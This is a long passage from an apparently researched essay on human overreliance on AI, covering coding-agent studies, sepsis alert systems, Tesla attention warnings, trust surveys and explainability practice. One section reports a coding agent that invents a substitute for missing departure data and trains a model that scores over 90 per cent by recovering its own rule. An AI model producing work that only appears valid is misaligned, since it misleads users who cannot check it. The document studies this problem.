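Permission prompts let users judge whether an action is safe to take, but not whether the work is any good. The café owner could approve or refuse every command correctly and still get a booking page that accepts two parties for the same table.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people notice such errors. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent for six small programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment identifying the problem. In the last two, it had an error that the check missed. The instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functions.

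Participants fixed the hidden errors in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they still rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

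Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked their work were a better guide to whether they had caught an error than their ratings of confidence. Sixteen people fixed one hidden error and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the task they got right. Asking users "how carefully did you check this?" could therefore be more informative than asking "are you confident?", though people would soon learn which answer let them continue.

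People fixed 28 per cent of the hidden errors in the first half of the study and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing the results of their first three tasks. Practice may explain some of this improvement. Feedback on the errors they had missed may also have helped, but most users don't get such feedback. A visible failure may also have made people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference needs to be tested with more people.

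Someone can be very used to working with an AI agent and still be unable to judge its work. Participants with more experience of AI agents did not find more errors, but those with more skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden errors, and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic task in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud as they worked with a coding agent. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, an assignment the company had once used to hire data scientists.

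The data did not record who had left, as stated in the instructions. On its own, the agent invents a substitute for this information and usually makes the same mistake. For example, it might count anyone who works long hours and attends few meetings as having left, then train a model to predict who "left" from those same two measures. The model scores over 90 per cent because it recovers the agent's own rule, and it has learned nothing about real departures.

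Fifteen participants produced a trained model. Eleven of these models had this flaw, and none of the people who made them noticed it. Only two participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists.

People who left more of the work to the agent finished more of the assignment but understood less of the result. Participants who scored in the upper half of the scale for understanding had completed 30 per cent of the required work on average, while the others had completed 76 per cent. Two designers submitted everything the assignment asked for but could not explain how their models worked or identify that the data had no record of departures. One of them had sent the agent only two prompts.

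According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the results support this only weakly. Work by people with good understanding earned 62 per cent of the available points for validity, compared with 51 per cent for the rest, and this difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favours people who did less, because the researchers left out criteria that didn't apply. Someone who never trained a model, for example, lost no points for a flawed one.

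The 30-minute limit also makes some of the trade-off between finishing and understanding inevitable, because people who spent time exploring the data had less time to complete the report. Job applicants originally had several days. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The clearest result is that 11 people submitted a model with a basic flaw and didn't know it.

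Participants' trust in AI before the session predicted how confident they were in their work afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but not how complete or valid that work was. Many also misjudged their own involvement. Of the 12 participants with less data-science expertise, seven left more to the agent than they had said they usually would, and none left less. However, their earlier answers described their normal work, and this task was unfamiliar to most of them.

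### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals can have someone other than the treating doctor check a system's alerts. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system, in its emergency department in 2018. The system estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, which can kill quickly but is hard to recognise early. Its alerts go to a specialist nurse rather than directly to emergency doctors. The nurse watches a list of patients on a tablet, reads the records of those at high risk and phones the doctor, who decides what to do.

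Sendak, Elish and colleagues described the project in *The Human Body Is a Black Box* (2020). Its developers worked with clinicians to define the problem, tested the model on Duke's own patients, left decisions to doctors and kept collecting comments from staff after the launch. The developers put much less effort into explaining individual predictions. Doctors knew what the tool was for and could question the nurse who called, so they had much of what supporters of reliability without explanation say users need.

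The nurse also makes the system easier for the doctor to use. Instead of another warning on a screen, the doctor gets a phone call about a patient whose records someone has already read. But this takes nurses' time, and they have to judge when to call and how to persuade a busy doctor. Sendak and Elish's account comes from people who built the system or studied it closely. It describes how staff came to accept the tool, but it is not a controlled test of whether more patients survived.

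Hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, before outsiders had published much about its accuracy. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's score crossed the alert threshold in 18 per cent of stays, but it missed 67 per cent of patients who developed sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

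A doctor who ignored most of those alerts would have been acting reasonably, and a more persuasive interface would have made things worse. Epic objected that the study had not adjusted the model to the hospital, as Epic's customers were supposed to do. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

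The contrast between the two systems suggests, but doesn't prove, that Duke's approach to staff made the difference. Duke had also built its model for its own patients, and the Michigan researchers measured accuracy, while the Duke paper was mostly about acceptance. Careful introduction can help staff rely on a good model, but it doesn't make a model's predictions more accurate.

### Attention warnings in cars

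A driver alone in a car has to check the system herself. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed on some roads, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. For years, the car checked whether she was paying attention mainly by detecting small forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a message, then sounded a warning, and eventually disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

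These warnings make the system less convenient for the sake of safety, but having a hand on the wheel is only loosely related to paying attention. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings. In about half of these cases, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers soon learned to stop the warnings by nudging the wheel, which they could do while thinking about something else.

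The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reviewed 956 crashes in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part, and concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that let them do so little. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars for a software update that made the warnings more prominent and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

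In April 2024, the regulator began to examine whether the update was enough. Crashes had continued after it, and drivers could reverse part of it. Tesla has also moved towards checking drivers' attention with a camera inside the car. In 2024, it began to drop the steering-wheel prompts in its more advanced system, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", for as long as the camera detected that the driver was watching the road.

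The camera could improve safety and comfort, since a nudge of the wheel no longer satisfies the check and an attentive driver has nothing extra to do. But it still measures where the driver is looking, not what she has noticed. The permission prompts had a similar weakness, because they recorded that the user clicked, not whether they understood the command.

### Overreliance in incident records

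Experiments and company data cover particular products. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader view using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. The researchers gave three language models the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents and asked whether each incident involved overreliance. They counted only the 147 incidents, or 11 per cent, that all three models classified as involving overreliance.

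In one well-known case of overreliance from this period, lawyers filed a court brief with six citations invented by a chatbot. The number of such incidents has grown as AI has spread, and their share of all incidents has not fallen over the decade.

The count of 147 is very uncertain. One researcher classified 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers. The reported agreement rates imply that the researcher and the models both found overreliance in 26 incidents and both found none in 52. Only the models found it in 11, and only the researcher did in another 11. If the same error rates held across the whole database, the models would have wrongly counted about 44 of the 147 incidents and missed around 200 others. The true share would then be closer to a quarter than a tenth.

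That estimate is rough too. It relies on one person's judgement, and the paper describes the sample inconsistently. Half of the 100 incidents were supposed to be ones the models had labelled as overreliance, but the paper's table gives 37 per cent. A short description also often gives too little detail to judge whether someone should have checked. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend using the labels only to describe trends.

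A larger limitation of incident records is that they leave out the times when people relied on AI and benefited, so they can't be used to work out how often overreliance happens. They also include few cases of underreliance, because these often go unnoticed. A doctor who ignores a correct alert may never learn that it was correct, and neither may the patient's family, whereas a lawyer who files cases invented by AI makes the news.

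### Use without trust

In surveys, many people report using AI without saying they trust it. In 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Sixty-six per cent said they used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent said they were willing to trust it. At least one in five therefore used it regularly without being willing to trust it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84 per cent used AI tools or planned to, while 46 per cent distrusted the accuracy of the output and 33 per cent trusted it.

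The questions don't match perfectly, since someone who distrusts "AI" in general may trust the one program she uses to correct her spelling. Still, people can have good reasons to use a tool they don't trust. Their employer may expect it, they may only need a first draft that they will rewrite anyway, or they may have no better option. The designer with the lowest trust in the think-aloud study told the researchers, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to."

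People who use a system without trusting it can avoid harm by checking its output, but many users don't check and some can't. In the Melbourne survey, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. The designer, who distrusted the agent, kept reading what it wrote but admitted that she couldn't pick out the problems.

Trust is even harder to infer from product logs. Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise in automatic approval reflects growing trust, but acknowledges that some users may just be setting up the product as they like it. Users may also be tired of clicking to approve actions. Automated review has been the default for new Claude Code users on most plans since August 2026, so a rise in its use since then is no evidence that people trust it more. The café owner's booking agent may run all afternoon without asking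 her anything because she trusts it completely, or because she has never opened the settings.

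## How researchers and developers choose the balance

The café owner can choose whether to use a check or an explanation only if the product offers one. Its developers decided in advance whether the assistant would link each sentence it writes to the lease or list the clauses it left out.

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people from 20 companies to learn how companies make such choices. Most were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and their fields included banking, healthcare and social media. They described interpretability, or how well people can understand a model, as both a property of the model and something colleagues negotiate.

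Hong and colleagues sort the people involved into three roles. Model builders design and test the model. Model breakers, who include subject experts, product managers and auditors, look for faults in it. Model consumers use the results, and they often work for the same company as the builders. A bank's loan officer can therefore complain to the builders directly, which the café owner can't do.

People want different things from an explanation, so one that satisfies an auditor may be useless to a customer. A data scientist working in healthcare learned that doctors wanted the five facts they always look at, not a ranking of 200. Sales staff at a bank wanted reasons that would help them turn a refused loan into an approved one. Auditors wanted to know that the model was lawful, and many of the interviewees named compliance as a main reason for explaining models.

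Many interviewees also said that persuading colleagues to trust a model often came before other goals. One, who had built models for several large companies, described giving internal auditors charts and other information until they trusted his work. His team then had more freedom in choosing models and faced less monitoring. Explanations can therefore reduce checking inside a company before any customer sees the product, though in this case that may have been reasonable if the models were good. A few interviewees implied that colleagues found it comforting just to have an explanation, as a sign that somebody had been careful.

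Hong and colleagues found their interviewees through acquaintances and chose people who had dealt with these questions. The interviews therefore show how such negotiations go, but not how many companies have them.

### Deadlines and the numbers a team reports

In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) cite earlier research in which AI practitioners were under pressure to quickly produce something saleable, sometimes sacrificing practices that users valued. Teams in a hurry also tend to measure what is easy to count. One practitioner told Vereschak and colleagues that he could consider users' trust unbroken if people used his product and few complained.

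By that standard, the contract assistant would do very well, because customers can't complain about omissions they haven't noticed.

Suppose the developer tests two versions on 1,000 customers each, and 50 summaries in each group omit a costly clause (the numbers are invented). With the simple version, 950 customers finish and save their summaries, but only five of the 50 affected customers notice the omission. The other version lists the clauses that the summary doesn't cover. With that version, 35 of the 50 notice, but only 800 customers finish. A team's choice between them will depend on whether its target is for completed summaries or for omissions caught.

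Software can count completed summaries for almost nothing, but to count the omissions, the developer has to pay a lawyer to read a sample of leases. The developer also needs to know what the 150 extra customers who gave up did next. If they took their leases to a lawyer, the second version did them no harm, but if they signed without reading anything, it may have done more harm than good. Satisfaction scores wouldn't settle the question either, because people tend to find a design more complex when it forces them to think.

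### What practitioners weigh against explanation

For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues asked 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German, what they had to give up to make a system explainable. Nine practitioners mentioned security and privacy, seven mentioned accuracy, and six mentioned computing speed and other resources.

Explanations can create a security problem, as in one practitioner's example of a system that detects fraudulent car insurance claims. If the insurer explains in detail why it flagged a claim, honest customers can correct mistakes, but fraudsters learn what to change next time. The practitioner thought some explanation might still be necessary, for legal reasons and to answer customers' concerns.

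The claim about accuracy is more doubtful as a general rule. One practitioner said that "better explainability leads to poor results", because the models that people can read are simpler. That is sometimes true, but Kaur and others, whose experiment with data scientists is described below, trained a readable model and a more complex one on the same census data and found them about equally accurate (90.7 and 90.4 per cent). A company working with a table of ages, jobs and incomes may lose no accuracy by choosing the readable model, but it has no readable option if it needs a model that can summarise a lease.

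Habiba and colleagues do not list the user's time among the main trade-offs, although the café owner would notice lost time first. The issue came up indirectly when the practitioners talked about communication. Ten of the 14 found it hard to explain their systems to people without technical training. For technical colleagues, they had standard tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a result, but they had no standard method for end users. One said that a developer has to find "a good compromise" over how much to tell people. Kizilcec similarly advises avoiding both too little and too much transparency, but nobody in the interviews had a way to find that compromise.

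Another practitioner, a safety expert in the car industry, thought that describing the inner workings would overwhelm users and suggested giving them measures of performance and robustness that they could understand. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees was on a team that had constrained its model so that a higher grade or test score could never count against an applicant. Users could rely on that guarantee without knowing anything else about how the model worked.

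### What the people affected ask for

Vereschak and colleagues compared seven AI practitioners with seven "decision subjects", people whose job applications, loans or access to services had depended partly on an AI system. Most decision subjects never use the system themselves. The café owner would be one if a landlord used AI to decide whether to accept her as a tenant.

The two groups largely agreed about what trust is, and their accounts were close to Lee and See's definition. Some in both groups added that the task must be complex, because a person who can easily see whether an answer is right doesn't need to trust it. The practitioners also distinguished trust from use. One pointed out that people may follow a system's advice because they have no alternative.

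Practitioners and decision subjects differed more about how to earn trust. Several practitioners stressed openness about how they worked, such as how they had prepared their data, but no decision subject mentioned this. Practitioners wanted the public to know more about AI in general, while decision subjects doubted that general lessons would help them and wanted to know about the particular system. Both groups wanted more interactive systems. Practitioners wanted users to be able to explore a recommendation and ask for more explanation, but decision subjects wanted to be able to dispute it. One wished he could point out something the system had missed.

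One person affected by AI-assisted decisions also doubted that busy staff would read explanations, since anyone with time to check them could have made the decision without AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments support this doubt when checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, but not when the explanation makes an error obvious.

These differences are only suggestive, because each group had just seven people, recruited partly among friends and colleagues. The decision subjects also had not dealt with the practitioners' systems. Still, a team that asks only its own engineers what makes a system trustworthy could easily focus on describing the training data when a rejected applicant mainly wants a way to appeal.

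### Whether experts understand on users' behalf

If the café owner can't understand a model herself, she might hope that its developers do. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how well data scientists understand models when they use interpretability tools.

They gave 11 people at a large technology company a model that predicted from American census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants had a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each fact about a person, so that each contribution can have its own chart. The other five had a more complex model and SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for each prediction among the facts behind it. All of them had a printed tutorial. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise:

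| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994, so the model might not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| The ages of some high earners had become 38, the average | 4 |
| Two columns held the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

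The researchers asked directly whether a model from 1994 would still work, which probably explains the result in the top row. The last four problems were in the data, and participants had to notice their effects in the charts. They noticed them 11 times out of a possible 44, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the artificial jump in income at age 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it."

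Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. They showed about half of them charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important facts appeared to matter most. This group was less confident than the rest that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to put the model into use. About two-thirds of all respondents leaned towards using it.

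One axis of each chart showed a score, which only 1.9 to 5.6 per cent of people described accurately, depending on the chart. About half completely misunderstood it, often taking it for the model's prediction, and many of the rest just repeated the axis label. Some may have known more than they typed into the online survey, and a person can read the most important fact off a chart without being able to define the score. But a data scientist who mistakes a score for a prediction could easily mislead people who depend on her.

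People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model. Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and some of the relationships were weak. Experience accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in how reasonable people found the model. It also didn't guarantee that people would notice problems. One person with two months' experience worried about the jump in income in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw rearranged charts and found no "red flags".

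These results weaken the claim that experts understand AI systems on everyone else's behalf. In Hardwig's account, a layperson can rely on an expert because the expert has the evidence. But some of the data scientists trusted the tools because the tools were popular and freely available, so they were relying on other people too. If those people were doing the same, the café owner's trust would depend on a long line of experts, none of whom had checked the tools.

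The participants in Kaur's study were new to the model and had little time with it, whereas a team that has worked on a model for a year knows much more about its data. The participants also had only one kind of evidence, while a developer can test a model on thousands of new cases without understanding any charts. The study therefore doesn't show that developers know nothing about their own products. Its findings are mainly evidence against relying on experts' knowledge of the mechanism, and a good reason to ask an expert what she tested rather than whether she understands the system.

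People using the GAM read their charts more accurately than people using SHAP, and found the work less demanding. The GAM was easier both to use and to understand because it displayed a simpler model instead of hiding a complicated one.

### What a written policy changes

Laws and company policies increasingly require developers to explain their systems to the public. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 194 developers wrote such explanations for a device that photographs the eye to screen for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Nurses or volunteers would use the device in mobile clinics and patients' homes. The developers were graduate students on a software engineering course, and 29 per cent had worked in industry. They had to provide general information about the device and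 explain an individual diagnosis.

In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy. The short versions asked for plain-language documentation, and the long ones added a detailed list that included the device's limits, the data it used and how to report harm. At each length, one version said the policy's purpose was to help people work with AI, another said it was to preserve their dignity, and a third gave no purpose.

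The different versions of the policy made little difference. Most students reported the model's accuracy whether or not their version required it, and few named the organisation responsible, although every version required this. Nearly all the explanations of a diagnosis marked parts of the eye image that had influenced the model, but the students often didn't explain what the marks meant. One student printed the raw numbers for the top row of pixels. The students seem to have provided what they already knew how to produce, and they often claimed to have complied with the policy.

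In the second experiment, Nahar and colleagues gave 70 students the long policy, told them they were writing for nurses and patients, and graded them on compliance. More of them met most of the requirements than in the first experiment, but only 47 per cent explained how to report misuse or harm and only 20 per cent described the personal data used. The writing hardly improved. The researchers judged that 86 per cent of the explanations for patients needed knowledge of machine learning, compared with 88 per cent in the first experiment. Only four explanations of a diagnosis were easy enough for a reader of about 14.

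Grading did help in one respect. More students described the model in its practical setting rather than in isolation, especially in the general information for nurses. Grading may not be the only cause, because the second group also knew their audience and took the course in a different semester.

Nahar and colleagues themselves judged the explanations, without testing them on patients. The students also had no nurse or designer to help them. The experiments therefore show what can happen when a company gives its engineers a policy without further help, as some companies do. One student thought that engineers should spend their time on "actual systems" rather than on documentation, and an employer with a deadline may well agree.

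A few students did write explanations that a patient could use. One named the condition, described how it could affect the patient's sight and told her to see an eye specialist urgently. The clinicians the researchers consulted wanted little more than this: the result, the personal data used, the next step and a number to call. They would leave out the marked image, making the explanation easier to read and leaving the checking to the specialist, who is better able to do it.

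### Two sets of working advice

Large companies have tried to give product teams more practical help. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter in the company's People + AI Guidebook, starts from the aim that users should trust a system in some situations and double-check it in others. Its advice depends mostly on what is at stake and on whether the user can do anything with the information:

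| Situation | Advice | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| A phone camera adjusts to the light | Explain nothing | Ease |
| A navigation app estimates a daily commute | An explanation may be unnecessary | Ease |
| The same app estimates a trip to the airport | Say that traffic data refreshes only once an hour | Checking |
| A running app suggests a route after dark | Say that it has no data on street lights | Checking |
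| A confidence figure would not affect the user's decision | Consider leaving it out | Ease |
| The system is unsure of its answer | Show several possible answers | Checking |

For most other cases, Google PAIR recommends a partial explanation, which covers only what affects the user's decision. The street-light warning is a good example, because the runner can read it in a few seconds and learn exactly what she has to judge for herself. A contract assistant could also say that it had not read the schedules at the back of a lease.

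Other parts of the advice distinguish less carefully between trust and appropriate trust. Google PAIR suggests automating more "when trust is high, or risk of error is low". A low risk of error justifies removing a check, but high trust does not, because the user may be wrong to trust the system. Muir and Moray's operators monitored the automation less as they trusted it more, so a product that also removes checks as trust rises would make misplaced trust harder to detect.

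The questions that Google PAIR proposes for user research have the same problem. They cover how much people trust a recommendation, what would increase their trust and how satisfied they are with an explanation, but not whether people can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. A team could therefore use all of the questions and still build a persuasive product that is often wrong.

*Appropriate Reliance on Generative AI*, a Microsoft review (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, which is similar to how researchers measure reliance. A satisfaction survey can't establish whether users do this. The review covers ways to encourage checking, such as showing uncertainty and using cognitive forcing, and notes that explanations can either reduce or increase overreliance.

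Microsoft's review therefore gives more weight to checking, and Google's chapter gives more to a comfortable experience, though both aim at well-placed trust. A designer deciding what to put on a screen will find more to copy in Google's examples, but Microsoft's definition gives her a better way to test the result. She could use Google's examples to design the contract assistant and Microsoft's definition to test whether users catch its omissions.

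### Studying users before building

Designers can also study the people who will use a system before deciding what it should explain. For example, researchers at the atmospheric research centre NCAR and their partners interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters about two experimental AI models, one for severe hail and the other for storm type (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, 2024). They asked how forecasters decide which guidance to use, and how a model's training, inputs, performance and developers affected their judgement of it.

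The forecasters decided whether to trust a model over time, not when they first heard about it. Even if a design team explains a model well on the first day, forecasters still need a chance to compare its predictions with real storms. They can do this well because they know the subject and soon find out whether the hail fell. The café owner has neither advantage, so a developer who copied the method would have to give her the record of past errors that forecasters can build up for themselves. Interviews also show only what people say they need, not whether they then rely on a model when it is right.

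DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran an explainable AI programme for about four years from 2017. Its aim was for users to understand AI systems, "appropriately trust" them and manage them effectively. Because the goal was appropriate trust, an explanation that made someone rightly reject a system's advice would count as a success.

In a 2021 retrospective on DARPA's explainable AI programme, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. The researchers also concluded that explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and that no single kind of explanation suits every user.

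The point about effort is consistent with the flat-price experiments, in which people with the full formula on screen overlooked a flat's three bathrooms. The claim that explanations help most when the AI is wrong is harder to accept as a general rule, because in two of the three tasks that Bansal and colleagues used, explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. The programme's teams worked on many systems and tasks, so both results could be right in their own settings. Gunning and one of his co-authors on the retrospective had managed the programme, which is a reason to prefer the individual experiments where they conflict with the summary.

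### Whether users' doubt is the problem

The computer scientists Peter Lewis, Stephen Marsh and Jeremy Pitt object to the way people talk about "trustworthy AI". They think it leads developers to treat users' doubt as the problem. When people hesitate to use a system, developers try to reassure them, even though the fault may lie in the system or in the decision to use it at all.

Evidence from practitioners gives this criticism some support. Hong and colleagues' interviewees used explanations to win over sceptical colleagues, and Google PAIR tells teams to ask users what would increase their trust. Someone who asks how to make the café owner less doubtful has already assumed that her doubt is a mistake.

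A developer can make a system more trustworthy without persuading anyone to trust it. If an assistant that reviews contracts misses fewer clauses, its users are better off even if their opinion of it never changes. People can also be wrong to distrust a system. Operators in some paper mills rejected controllers that would have helped them, and telling them how well the controllers worked would not have been manipulation. Lee and See's aim of matching trust to capability allows for both improving a system and correcting mistaken distrust, and it sometimes requires people to trust a system less.

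This reply works only if a team is prepared to find that users trust its product too much. Suppose the developer of the contract assistant learns that it often fails on land leases, and adds a warning that leads half of the customers with such leases to go to a lawyer instead. If her company records them as lost users to win back, Lewis, Marsh and Pitt are right about that company, whatever its policy on appropriate trust.
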